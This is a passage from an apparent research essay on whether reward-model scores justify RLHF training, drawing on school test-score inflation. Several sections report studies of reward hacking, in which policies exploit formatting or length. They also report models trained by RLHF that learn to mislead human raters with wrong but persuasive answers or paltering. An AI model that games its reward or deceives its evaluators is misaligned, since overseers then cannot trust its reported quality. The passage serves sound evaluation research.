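If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times as long. The result applies to true quality as well as to the reward score.

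They then prove that for any starting policy, training on some perfectly accurate reward model improves true quality arbitrarily slowly, while training on some almost completely inaccurate one improves it quickly. The inaccurate model scores one excellent answer far above all others and ranks the rest in the wrong order. With a thousand possible answers, it ranks at most 0.2% of pairs correctly. These ranking errors matter little if the policy already writes the excellent answer often enough to learn from it.

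Another theorem shows that the better of two reward models can depend on the starting policy, because a reward model may give clearly different scores to one policy's answers and nearly equal scores to another's. This fits the mismatches in *RewardBench 2*, although nobody has shown that low variance in the scores caused them. The theorems about better and worse teachers assume a policy much simpler than a real language model, and they prove only that such reward models exist. Razin and colleagues stress that accurate reward models are not inherently poor teachers.

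To test the theory, the researchers trained five reward models on different mixtures of comparisons. Some comparisons were between answers from the policy, a small model called Pythia-2.8B, and others were between answers from other models. Another reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the preferences and stood in for true quality. The researchers made a sixth reward model by squeezing ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order. The table leaves out two of the intermediate mixtures.

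| Share of comparisons from the policy itself | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed version improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.40 with accuracy. An average of the two measures had the highest correlation, 0.94. For the first couple of passes, training on one of the imperfect reward models raised ArmoRM's score faster than training on ArmoRM directly. With longer training, the gains from imperfect reward models leveled off sooner and could reverse.

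These correlations rest on only six reward models, and the squeezed one, which has perfect accuracy but low variance, lowers the correlation for accuracy. Among the five ordinary ones, variance and accuracy on the policy's own answers rose together, so the experiment can't separate their effects there. The table shows more clearly that a benchmark built from other models' answers would rank the reward model in the third row above the one in the first, although the third-row model was worse at judging the answers that training would start from. Razin and colleagues report that training with reward models of this kind worked poorly and tended to cause reward hacking, in which the score rises without a matching gain in quality.

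Variance affects how fast the policy learns, but not whether it learns the right thing. A second experiment used four publicly available reward models. Of these, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy, and training on it produced the largest gains in its own score. But it was also inaccurate, and those gains did not carry over to true quality. The repair company could measure variance and accuracy before training by sampling answers from its own assistant and asking tradespeople to compare them.

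### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Some developers use a language model as the reward model. It reads two answers, writes an assessment and names the better one. Researchers call this a generative reward model. Developers can check its written reasons as well as its verdict.

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two of these judges, the specialized RRM-32B and the general-purpose model Qwen3-14B. They turned the four-way choices of *RewardBench 2* into pairs and left out the Ties subset, so the accuracies below are higher than on the original benchmark. HelpSteer3 and PPE-Preference are collections of human preferences.

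| Benchmark | Correct verdicts, RRM-32B | Correct verdicts, Qwen3-14B | Share with unsound reasons, RRM-32B | Share with unsound reasons, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 88.5% | 87.9% | 36.7% | 20.1% |
| HelpSteer3 | 74.7% | 74.1% | 59.0% | 40.0% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.1% | 65.2% | 62.4% | 36.9% |

The last two columns give the share of correct verdicts that came with an unsound reason, which Lai and colleagues call spurious correctness. In their example, a user says a presentation went terribly. One answer is sympathetic and uses bullet points, and the other is about the amygdala. The judge rightly prefers the sympathetic answer, but it does so because of the bullet points.

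The researchers then used PPO to train a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, separately on each judge's verdicts. An answer received +1 if the judge preferred it to a fixed answer from another model, and −1 otherwise. The reward rose steadily in both runs. With Qwen3-14B as the judge, the policy's average on eight tests of science, coding, conversation and other skills rose from 53.9 to 59.1. With RRM-32B, the average collapsed. Answers much longer than the fixed one counted as losses, so unlimited padding can't explain the collapse.

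Across all the trained policies, the correlation between a judge's accuracy and the policy's results was only 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark. When a verdict counted as correct only if its reason was also sound, the correlation was 0.92 to 0.96. But there were apparently just seven policies, and one that collapsed strongly affects these figures. Without it, the published results give correlations of about 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter measure. The stricter measure still predicts results better, but accuracy alone also seems useful.

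A more direct experiment supports the same conclusion. Lai and colleagues trained new judges in two ways, rewarding either any correct verdict or only a correct verdict with a sound reason. The two 8-billion-parameter judges had almost the same accuracy on all three benchmarks, but the policy trained on the first averaged 57.6 and the policy trained on the second averaged 59.7. With the 14-billion-parameter judges, the averages were 59.4 and 61.7, though the second judge was also somewhat more accurate than the first.

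Rewarding a judge only for correct verdicts could also make its reasons worse. On HelpSteer3, this raised the larger judge's accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5%, but it also raised the share of correct verdicts with unsound reasons from 40.0% to 46.9%. Benchmark accuracy is itself a score, so training a judge to raise it can make it a less reliable sign of sound reasoning.

The weakest part of the study is its standard for a sound reason. The model Gemini-3-Pro wrote the reference reasons and also decided whether each judge's reasons matched them. For two of the benchmarks, it was given the winning answer and asked to explain why it won, so it would have produced reasons for a wrong label too. Gemini-3-Pro's rate of unsound reasons on *RewardBench 2* was 1.7%, the lowest of any model tested, as one would expect if it favors reasons like its own. People checked 53 of its decisions and mostly agreed,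 but all 53 concerned one judge on one benchmark. Lai and colleagues also acknowledge that a preference can have more than one good reason.

In Messick's theory, evidence of this kind belongs to the substantive aspect of validity, and testing specialists call it evidence about response processes. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. A teacher has to read the working to see that the pupil will fail on most other fractions. Likewise, a judge that gives bullet points higher scores may do well on a benchmark where better answers happen to have them, and then fail in training, like the reward model that scored only safety warnings. This extends Messick's idea a little, because the process belongs to the scorer instead of the person taking the test.

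### What happens inside a reward model

Pupils sometimes guess an answer and then write down a respectable method, so their working can be misleading. A judge's written reason may also differ from whatever produced its verdict. An ordinary reward model returns only a number, without reasons, so researchers can try to examine its internal computations instead.

Each layer of the network adds something to the numbers in the final weighted sum, so researchers can split a score exactly into contributions from each part of the network, a method called linear attribution. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, tested whether the parts with the largest contributions matter most in two reward models, ArmoRM and one from the Skywork series, each with 64 parts. One part at a time, Nadaf replaced the activity produced by the preferred answer with that produced by the rejected one and measured how much the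 score changed.

The two measures ranked the parts differently. The average correlation between them was −0.26 for the Skywork model and −0.03 for ArmoRM, where 1 would mean identical rankings. On a pair of answers about helpfulness, the Skywork model's last layers made the largest contributions, but replacing their activity had almost no effect, while replacing activity in the first layer changed the score by 30 points.

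Nadaf explains that other parts of the model can compensate for a late layer, whereas everything after the early layers depends on them. For the same reason, a large effect in the first layer doesn't show that the reward model decides there which answer is better. The comparison used only three pairs of answers for each reward model, although other parts of the study used about 695. It shows that attribution can fail badly as a guide to causes, but not how often it does.

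Another of his results should be read with similar caution. He identified directions in the Skywork model's internal state that were supposed to represent qualities such as confidence and hedging. Pushing the state toward hedging raised the score almost as much as pushing it toward confidence. Since confident and hedged answers are near opposites, the directions probably captured something that the examples of both had in common.

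For now, changing the answers is probably a more reliable way to find out what a score responds to. The repair company could take a good answer, remove its bullet points without changing the advice, and see how far the score falls. It could then restore the bullet points and remove a necessary safety step. If removing the bullet points lowers the score more, the company has learned that the score for that answer depends more on the bullet points than on the safety step, without interpreting the reward model's internal workings. Nadaf includes probes of this kind for length, confidence and formatting, but only two or three pairs for each, so a developer would need to write many more.

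### Forecasts from other training runs

A forecast also has to specify how long training will last. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares judges with extra training against off-the-shelf ones, each with 4 billion parameters. When the judges reasoned before giving a verdict, the policy trained on the judge with extra training peaked at a rating of 803. By step 460 its rating had fallen to 501, below the 542 of the policy trained on the off-the-shelf judge. When the judges answered immediately, the one with extra training kept its advantage throughout. Recording only the best checkpoint, as Malik and colleagues did, would have missed the fall to 501. In a separate experiment with successive versions of one judge, the most accurate version was not the best one to train on.

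*PoEM* (2026) uses past training runs instead of a benchmark to predict the result of training on a new reward model. It combines policies that developers have already trained on other reward models. In one test, the new reward model had 8 billion parameters and scored 84.1 on *RewardBench 2*. The existing policies had been trained on five smaller reward models in the same family, which scored between 61 and 76.

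A combination of those policies matched the full gain in reward score from training on the large reward model. On 325 of 347 prompts, the combination was closer to the policy trained on the large reward model than a second policy trained on that same model was. The differences in benchmark scores did not indicate that the smaller reward models could together reproduce the result.

The method depends on having suitable related models. All six reward models were trained on the same preference data, and a combination of the five smaller ones accounted for 87% of the variation in the large one's scores for the same prompt. Nine reward models from other groups accounted for only 55%. The method also predicts only the policy's behavior and reward, not whether its answers will be better. But a developer with the right set of policies could have people read the predicted answers before paying for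 the full training run.

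## What happened when school test scores became targets?

American schools came under pressure to raise test scores long before anyone trained a language model on a reward score. *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* (Ho and Polikoff, 2025) reports that by 1999, 16 states had the legal authority to reorganize low-performing schools, and 13 paid rewards to successful ones. The No Child Left Behind Act, passed by Congress in 2001, then required every state to set targets for the share of students who scored "proficient" on its tests, rising to 100% in 2014. Schools that kept missing their targets faced sanctions as severe as closure. Measurement specialists have therefore had decades to study what happens to a score when people try to raise it.

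Building on work by Daniel Koretz and Laura Hamilton, Ho and Polikoff conclude that validity evidence gathered when little depends on a test is not enough to justify using the test to hold schools accountable. Test developers have sometimes gathered evidence about what a student's score means and left others to justify judging schools by the scores. Ho and Polikoff warn that this risks confining measurement expertise to the meaning of student scores, even though the accountability use often follows. They want developers to expect that use from the start and look for the distortions it could cause. A reward model's accuracy on a benchmark is also low-stakes evidence, because the answers come from systems that nobody trained to raise that reward model's score.

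### Scores as information and as incentives

Haertel (2013), in *How is Testing Supposed to Improve Schooling?*, distinguished direct from indirect effects of testing. A direct effect occurs when someone acts on the information in a score, as when a college places a student in remedial algebra because he scored 60. An indirect effect occurs when the testing program itself changes what people do, regardless of any particular score. Students may study harder because a test is coming, and teachers may spend more time on a subject because the state has signaled its importance by testing it. Wiliam (2013), in a comment with the same title, called the distinction useful and could not think of a mechanism that Haertel's framework left out.

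Suppose a teacher announces a spelling test, the class studies for a week, and the teacher loses the papers before marking them. The students still learned to spell the words, although nobody saw a score. A perfectly accurate test could also fail to improve anyone's spelling. The case for an indirect use therefore depends on the causal claim that students learned more than they would have without the test. A study of how well the test measures spelling can't establish that claim.

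For this reason, Ho and Polikoff count any sound estimate of an accountability policy's effects, compared with a policy of less testing or less accountability, as validity evidence for indirect uses. In one study they review, Dee and Jacob compared states where No Child Left Behind introduced accountability with states that already had it. They measured achievement with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that carries no direct rewards or penalties for teachers. The law raised elementary students' mathematics scores by about a quarter of a standard deviation but had no clear effect in some other grades and subjects.

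Other researchers compared schools that barely received a bad rating with schools that barely avoided one, because such schools are otherwise much alike. The pressure of a bad rating raised achievement in North Carolina, Wisconsin and Kentucky, made essentially no difference in Louisiana or Michigan, and had no effect or a negative one in New York State. Pressure on individual students and teachers had worse results. High school exit exams did not raise achievement and modestly lowered graduation rates, and a national study found that Obama-era teacher evaluation reforms had no effect on achievement.

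Ho and Polikoff conclude that school accountability often raises average achievement, but the National Academies' *Incentives and Test-Based Accountability in Education* (2011) found that effects measured on low-stakes tests tended to be small and were effectively zero for a number of programs. Ho and Polikoff attribute the difference partly to newer studies and partly to disagreement about what counts as small. They think a gain of even 0.2 standard deviations is worth having.

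Reinforcement learning on a reward score has features of both direct and indirect uses. Each update responds to the scores of particular answers, as in a direct use. But the developer wants to change the answers the policy will write later, so the justification also needs a comparison with what the policy would have been like without that training, which is the kind of evidence that supports an indirect use.

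### A test worth teaching to

Education systems adapt to the tests used to judge them. In *A systems approach to educational testing* (1989), Frederiksen and Collins included this adaptation in their concept of validity. They called a test systemically valid if it leads teachers and students to change what they do in ways that develop the ability the test is designed to measure. For example, someone who prepares for a driving test by driving around town becomes a better driver. If the test consisted of multiple-choice questions about driving, a learner could prepare for it without driving.

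Frederiksen and Collins recommended assessing skills directly where possible and teaching the people in the system how the assessment works. This was hard to do on a large scale. In the New Standards Project, 17 states and 6 urban districts tried to build assessments that had students do demanding tasks. Ho and Polikoff say the project met resistance from states that wanted their own standards, and it seems to have underestimated the time and money needed.

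By the same definition, a reward score would be systemically valid if training a policy to raise it made the policy's answers more helpful. The reward model in the earlier example scored only whether an answer included a safety warning, so its scores would not be systemically valid, even though they ranked existing answers well.

Supporters of accountability often propose a "test worth teaching to" as the solution. Koretz told Education Week (2008) that aligning tests and teaching with the most important goals is clearly good up to a point, but that any achievement test is a small sample from a large domain, much like a political poll. A pollster can learn about millions of voters from a thousand because the campaigns don't know who was polled. If a campaign could find those thousand voters and visit each one at home, its lead in the poll would be weak evidence of how the election would go.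 Teachers under pressure to raise scores have a similar incentive to concentrate on the material the test samples.

### When is a gain real?

Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001) argued in *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions* that traditional validation methods could not establish whether gains on a high-stakes test were meaningful. Their alternative starts from the elements of performance, which are the pieces of knowledge and skill that affect a score or matter to the conclusion people draw from it.

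Each element has a test weight, which is how much it contributes to the score, and an inference weight, which is how much it should count toward a conclusion such as "this student is good at mathematics". An important topic that the test omits has an inference weight but no test weight, which Messick calls construct underrepresentation. A trick for answering multiple-choice questions has only a test weight, so it adds construct-irrelevant variance.

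A gain is meaningful to the extent that students have improved on the elements that matter, in proportion to how much they matter. Score inflation is the part of the gain that goes beyond this. Whether a gain is inflated depends largely on what teachers and students did to produce it:

- **Better or longer teaching** of the whole subject produces real gains.
- **Reallocation** moves time and effort toward tested elements and away from untested ones. The result depends on what students lose.
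- **Coaching** improves performance on features of the test that aren't part of the subject, such as eliminating obviously wrong options and guessing among the rest.
- **Cheating** raises the score without any learning.

The National Academies imagine a test that covers three-quarters of eighth-grade mathematics and omits the quarter that typically requires the most complex thinking. Suppose this test is partly multiple choice, so skill at eliminating wrong options accounts for 10% of the score. The table adds invented results, out of 100, for a school that starts at 50 on every element.

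| Element | Inference weight | Test weight | Before | After better teaching | After reallocation | After coaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested topics | 75% | 90% | 50 | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| Untested topics | 25% | 0% | 50 | 60 | 30 | 50 |
| Eliminating wrong options | 0% | 10% | 50 | 50 | 50 | 90 |
| **Mathematics as a whole** | | | **50** | **60** | **52.5** | **50** |
| **Test score** | | | **50** | **59** | **59** | **54** |

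Better teaching and reallocation produce the same 9-point gain on the test. With better teaching, students gain 10 points in mathematics as a whole, so the test slightly understates their progress. With reallocation, they gain only 2.5 points, so 6.5 of the 9 points are inflation. The 4-point gain from coaching is all inflation.

Evidence gathered beforehand would not have revealed this difference. If schools that were strong on the tested topics were usually strong on the untested ones too, a validity study would have found that the test predicted mastery of the whole subject very well. That finding would have been correct at the time, but reallocation would then have broken the connection.

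Reallocation does no harm if teachers take the time from something with little or no inference weight. Closer alignment between a test and the curriculum may encourage useful changes of this kind, but Koretz (2005) argues in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores* that it isn't enough to prevent score inflation. In the example, all the tested topics are in the curriculum, but students still lose much of the quarter of the curriculum that the test leaves out.

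Inflation also depends on how well teachers can predict the test. Even if the first year's questions are a fair sample of the subject, teachers can learn which topics keep coming back. Ho and Polikoff describe a study of 138 pairs of state standards and tests, which found that the tests overemphasized some content and left out other areas year after year. Test developers have good reasons to repeat content, since some questions measure ability efficiently and others link one year's scores to the next, but the repetition also makes the test easier to prepare for.

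### State tests against a national test

Researchers detect inflation by comparing scores on the high-stakes test with scores on an audit test, a lower-stakes test of the same subject. A real gain should appear on both. Researchers often use NAEP as the audit test. A national panel decides what it covers, people other than the students' own teachers administer it, and each student answers only a sample of the questions, so the test can cover much more of the subject.

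In one well-known case, Texas students had to pass the state's test, the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills, to graduate, and the scores affected how teachers and principals were evaluated and sometimes how much they were paid. Scores rose so much in the 1990s that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, compared these gains with NAEP gains over similar four-year periods, expressing both in standard deviations. For scale, they note that third graders in small classes in Tennessee scored about 0.25 standard deviations higher in reading than those in large classes.

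Between 1994 and 1998, Texas fourth graders' reading scores on NAEP rose by 0.13 for white students and 0.15 for students of color, roughly in line with the rest of the country. Their gains on the state test ranged from 0.31 to 0.49. In fourth-grade mathematics, Texas students gained between 0.25 and 0.43 on NAEP, substantially more than the nation as a whole, but their gains on the state test were much larger still.

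The gap between Black and white students also differed between the two tests. On NAEP, the gap in fourth-grade reading was one standard deviation in 1998, slightly wider than in 1994. On the state test, it was about half as large and had narrowed considerably. Some of the narrowing could have occurred because some students were already near the maximum score and couldn't rise much further. But this ceiling would also have limited the state test's gains, so it can't explain why they were so large.

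In a separate study, Klein and colleagues gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the state test. Students who did well on the state test tended to do well on the others, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.53. The researchers then correlated the schools' average scores. Averaging normally strengthens correlations because individual errors cancel out, and schools' averages on the three other tests did correlate strongly with one another, at 0.71 to 0.88. But schools' averages on the state test had almost no relation to their averages on the other tests, with correlations from −0.07 to 0.21.

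One possible explanation is that some schools prepared much more intensively for the state test than others. This would raise scores across a whole school and distort comparisons between schools, but mostly preserve the order of students within each school. The 20 schools came from one part of Texas and weren't representative, and Klein and colleagues were reluctant to draw conclusions from them. But a reward model could fail in a similar way. It might rank the answers of any one policy fairly well, while the average scores of two policies gave little idea of which was better.

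Ho and Polikoff report comparisons from other states. In the table, gains are in standard deviations, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

| Comparison | State test gain | NAEP gain | NAEP gain as a share of state gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, fourth-grade reading, white students, 1994–98 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 42% |
| New York, eighth-grade math, 2005–09 | More than 0.5 | Less than 0.1 | Less than 20% |
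| 26 states, 2003–05 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 25% |
| Four states, math, per year, 1992–2003 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 56% |
| Four states, reading, per year, 1992–2003 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 33% |

The shares vary too much to give a general rate for converting state gains into real ones. An audit test also weights topics in its own way. In the worked example, an audit that omitted the same quarter of mathematics as the state test would show a 10-point gain after reallocation and seem to confirm the state's result. An audit that covered topics outside the state's curriculum could make the inflation look worse than it was.

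Students can benefit even when their scores are inflated. In the worked example, students still gained 2.5 points in mathematics after reallocation. In the four-state study, both NAEP and state scores rose. Ho and Polikoff also describe research by Deming and colleagues on Texas high schools in the 1990s, under the same accountability system. In schools at risk of a "Low Performing" label, the pressure raised state exam scores, and students were later more likely to finish college and earned more at age 25. In higher-performing schools the effect was negative, which the researchers attributed to schools moving weak students into categories exempt from testing. So a developer who finds that a reward score has risen faster than quality still needs to check whether quality rose, and by how much compared with the alternatives.

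### Do high stakes cause the inflation?

Richard Phelps disputes that high stakes cause score inflation. In *Source of Lake Wobegon*, named after the fictional town where all the children are above average, he sets out what researchers should find if they do. Inflation should be greater in grades close to a high-stakes event, such as a graduation test, and in state programs with higher stakes. Coaching should raise scores when researchers isolate it from other factors. He adds that if high stakes alone cause artificial gains, those gains should not be correlated with other factors such as lax test security, cheating by educators, motivation, or closer alignment between tests and curriculum.

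The prediction about other factors applies only to a very strong version of the claim. In Koretz's framework, stakes inflate scores by changing what people do, including through coaching, reallocation and cheating. A school with high stakes and lax security has both a reason and an opportunity to cheat, so a correlation between inflation and lax security would fit Koretz's account as well as Phelps's.

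Phelps's other predictions expose a weakness in the audits. A state test and NAEP differ in their stakes, but also in security, content, format and how hard students try. To isolate the effect of the stakes, researchers would need a state test that was just as predictable and insecure but had no consequences. If its scores also rose much faster than NAEP scores, something other than stakes would be responsible. The Texas study is strong evidence that most of the gains in reading did not carry over to another test, but without such a comparison it is weaker evidence about the cause.

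A common objection to these audits is that students may not try very hard on NAEP because their scores have no consequences. Klein and colleagues argued that any loss of effort should be fairly consistent from year to year. If it lowered the average by 5 points in both 1994 and 1998, the gain between those years would not change. This answers the objection for NAEP, but Ho and Polikoff point out that motivation could increase on the state test and stay the same on NAEP. The state's gain would then overstate how much more students had learned, even though nobody had coached them. Low-scoring students might also start opting out of the state test while still taking NAEP, which would raise the state's average without any teaching to the test.

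The Texas findings also seemed to contradict an earlier study from RAND, the research organization where Klein and colleagues worked. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* contrasted the two studies, as the earlier one had praised the state's NAEP gains. But Klein and colleagues had already explained in their paper's preface that the studies used different data and methods to investigate different questions. The earlier study compared states after adjusting for student characteristics and found that Texas tended to do better than other states. Texas schools could have been good by national standards even if their state test scores exaggerated their progress.

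It may matter less in practice whether the stakes or the poor security are more to blame, since the remedies overlap. Koretz and Béguin proposed adding audit questions to the state test. Some would cover important content that the test normally leaves out, and others would test familiar content in an unfamiliar form. If students improved on the usual questions but not on these, the state would have evidence of reallocation or coaching. However, it is hard to fit more questions into a test that is already full.

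Neal (2013), in *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives*, argues that education officials expect one system of tests to measure students' achievement and to produce performance ratings for educators. He proposes a separate test for each purpose. The test for tracking achievement over time would stay much the same from year to year and carry no stakes for teachers. The test for evaluating teachers and schools could change its content and format substantially every year, which would make it very hard to coach for. Its scores wouldn't need to be comparable across years, because they would be used to compare schools within a year, after taking account of their students' earlier scores.

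### How far reward models resemble school tests

Reward models share the features that make school tests vulnerable. The human comparisons behind a reward model are a small sample of the judgments people could make about answers. Padding an answer to raise its score resembles coaching, because length's test weight exceeds its inference weight. If annotators seldom check citations, citation accuracy is like an untested topic. A developer who keeps the same reward model throughout training also keeps the same scoring rule, whereas a state writes new test questions each year. By Neal's reasoning, this stability makes a reward model convenient for tracking progress but risky as a target.

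A pass mark can cause similar problems in schools and in model training. No Child Left Behind judged schools by the share of students above a cutoff, so teachers had a reason to concentrate on students just below it. Some studies found that they did, though others did not find the expected pattern in students' scores. If a reward is pass or fail, and a reinforcement learning method compares the answers to each prompt, a prompt where every answer fails provides no training signal. Training then concentrates on prompts where the policy already succeeds some of the time.

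The comparison is weaker for how people and policies respond to a target. Teachers have aims of their own. Many want their students to understand the subject, and most will not cheat. A study of unusual score patterns in Chicago estimated that about 5% of teachers had probably cheated. Ho and Polikoff report that even after decades of pressure, the content teachers taught often matched the official standards poorly. Training, by contrast, changes a policy directly, whether or not the policy knows about the score or wants to raise it. The KL penalty and the starting policy's initial behavior limit this change somewhat, but the developer decides how strong the penalty is.

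Reallocation may also work differently in policy training than in schools. A school day has a fixed number of hours, so more time on algebra usually means less on something else. Training a policy doesn't necessarily force that trade-off, so a developer has to measure what happens to the qualities that the score doesn't measure.

Optimization can also be far stronger in training than in schools. Teachers receive state test results once a year, often too late to help their current students, while a policy can receive a score for every answer it writes over thousands of updates. In the school comparisons above, NAEP scores generally rose, but more slowly than state scores. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold score eventually fell while the reward score kept rising. Schools therefore provide good evidence about how score inflation starts, but they may not show how bad it can become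 under stronger optimization.

Developers have some large advantages over schools. Education researchers can't observe how the same child would have done without the test, so they have to look for comparable states or schools. A developer can train two copies of the same starting policy with different rewards, or with the same reward and different values of τ, and compare the results. The developer can also stop training at any point and return to an earlier version if the latest one is worse. Developers can draw thousands of answers to the same prompt, whereas NAEP tests only some grades and subjects, and not every year.

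With these advantages, it is much easier to find out how training changed a policy's answers than whether it improved them. Texas could compare its results with a test that a national panel had designed to represent what students should know. The repair company can generate as many answers as it likes, but it still needs tradespeople to judge them and has to choose in advance what they should look for.

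## What evidence gathered during and after training could justify the use?

Once training begins, the repair company can examine the answers that training on the score produces. The table lists six kinds of evidence it could collect, roughly from weakest to strongest. The assumptions come from the argument for training on the score, set out earlier using Kane's method.

| Evidence | Assumption it supports | Main cost | How it can fail |
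|---|---|---|---|
| A second reward model also gives the new answers higher scores | The gain is not a quirk of one reward model | A separate set of comparisons | Both reward models learned the same mistake |
| The score still agrees with people about the new answers | The score tracks quality on the answers that training produces | A few hundred human comparisons per checkpoint | It says little about whether earlier training helped |
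| People prefer the new answers in blind comparisons | Quality has risen | Several hundred ratings by qualified people | The policy has learned to write answers that fool people |
| Audit measures kept out of training improve | The score rose for the intended reason | Checking facts or carrying out repairs | The faults are ones that nobody thought to check |
| Users get better results | The benefits outweigh the side effects | Thousands of users, some of whom may come to harm | People with bad results don't report them |
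| The policy does better than one trained on another reward, or on none | The score caused the gain, and no alternative is clearly better | Several training runs | The measure used to compare the policies is faulty |

### Does the score still work on the new answers?

The simplest check is to score each checkpoint's answers with a second reward model that training doesn't use. If the two scores move in opposite directions, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is reassuring only if the two reward models make different mistakes. Suppose each fails to penalize a missing safety step in 10% of answers. If their errors are unrelated, both fail on the same answer only 1% of the time. If both were trained on comparisons by annotators who seldom look for safety steps, the figure could be close to 10%. The company therefore needs different annotators and comparisons for the second reward model,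 and preferably a different base model.

Some developers train on several reward models at once and lower an answer's score when the models disagree about it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which such ensembles reduced reward hacking and another in which policies still exploited features that every member of the ensemble favored. In the paper's own experiments, an ensemble of three raised one small policy's win rate against human-written summaries from 27% to 60% but lowered another's from 16% to 6%.

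A better check is to measure the reward model's accuracy again. The company draws pairs of answers from the current checkpoint, asks tradespeople to choose the better answer in each pair, and counts how often they choose the higher-scoring one. Ono and colleagues tracked this accuracy during training, using a gold model in place of human judges, as in Gao's experiment. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, accuracy fell toward 50%, the level expected from guessing, as the policy moved away from its starting point, even though the score was still rising.

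Accuracy can fall without any harm, because training removes many bad answers and the remaining ones are harder to tell apart. The fall is mainly useful for predicting the effect of further updates. Suppose the score agrees with tradespeople on 62% of 400 new pairs. The sampling error is about 5 percentage points either way, so the score still carries some information, though much less than its original accuracy of 78% suggested. The company can't conclude that this checkpoint is better than the starting policy, because every pair came from the checkpoint.

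### Two checkpoints

To find out whether quality has risen, people have to judge the starting and trained policies' answers to the same questions, in random order and without knowing which policy wrote each one. In the following invented example, the company tests one checkpoint after 200 updates and another after 500, where it had planned to stop. Tradespeople rate answers to 400 new questions from the starting policy and both checkpoints. The table gives gains in scores and ratings, each in standard deviations across the starting policy's answers, so that the two can be compared.

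| | After 200 updates | After 500 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in reward score | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Gain in human ratings | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 95% range for the gain in ratings | 0.25 to 0.45 | 0.20 to 0.40 |
| Share of the score gain that carries over | 58% | 30% |
| 95% range for that share | 42% to 75% | 20% to 40% |

The ranges are based on an assumed correlation of 0.5 between ratings of two answers to the same question. The difference between two such ratings then has a standard deviation of 1, so an average over 400 questions has a standard error of 1/√400, or 0.05. Each range extends about two standard errors either way. The company can easily score many thousands of answers, so the table treats the gain in reward score as exact.

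Ratings normally rise somewhat less than scores. If the two had a correlation of 0.6 among the starting policy's answers, we would expect about 60% of the gain in scores to carry over to ratings, based on regression to the mean alone. The early checkpoint fits that expectation, but at the late one only half the expected amount carried over.

The results at both checkpoints support the claim that the trained policy writes better answers than the starting policy, at least in the tradespeople's judgment. Both checkpoints would probably also pass the company's own test, which requires tradespeople to prefer the trained policy's answers at least 60% of the time, because gains of 0.35 and 0.30 correspond to preferences of about 64% and 62%.

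Only the early checkpoint supports the further claim that raising the score was a good way to raise quality. Over the last 300 updates, the score rose by another 0.4. If ratings had kept rising with the score at the early rate, they would have risen by about 0.23, but they fell by 0.05 (95% range −0.15 to +0.05).

The data don't show that the later updates did harm, and the company would need ratings on about 3,100 questions to detect a fall of 0.05 reliably. It can choose a checkpoint without those ratings. The early one is better because the late one has moved further from the starting policy for no visible benefit. If the company had tested only the final version, it would have seen a successful result without learning that more than half of the training had brought no measurable improvement.

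### When answers fool the raters

Raters in a blind comparison don't know which policy wrote an answer, but they can still be persuaded by a wrong one. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied whether training makes this more common. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks with known right answers. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a given problem.

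The passage task used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users choose between two models' answers. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests available for the problem. People then judged outputs from the starting and trained policies without knowing which was which. They had 3 minutes for each question or 10 for each program, and earned more for correct verdicts.

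| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate before training | Raters' error rate after training | Rise in approval of wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% | 24.1 points |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% | 23.5 points |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% | 18.3 points |

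Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases, though a developer who relied on the raters' approval would have recorded all three as successes. In the first case, the raters did worse after training than if they had guessed.

In the programming experiment, Wen and colleagues chose the two simple tests because people in a pilot study had usually checked programs with a few simple tests of their own. They later found a correlation of 0.59 between this reward and their raters' verdicts, compared with 0.63 between one person and another. By this standard, the reward could replace a human rater almost as well as a second rater could. Training on it still produced programs that were partly wrong but passed the tests that raters wrote. The programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for.

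*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top satisfaction rating, which the paper describes as a 48% increase. In a marketplace test, the answers also contained more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements).

Wen and colleagues gave their raters only three minutes to check passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words. People with no time limit had been able to establish the right answers. The repair company can similarly have tradespeople check a small sample thoroughly, carrying out the repair if necessary, and then measure how often the quick raters approved wrong answers at each checkpoint.

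Suppose 70% of answers are right both before and after training, and quick raters approve 95% of the right ones. If their approval of wrong answers rises from 41% to 65%, as it did in the first experiment, overall approval rises from 79% to 86% even though the answers are no more accurate. The company would see this from the thorough checks and know to stop relying on the quick ratings.

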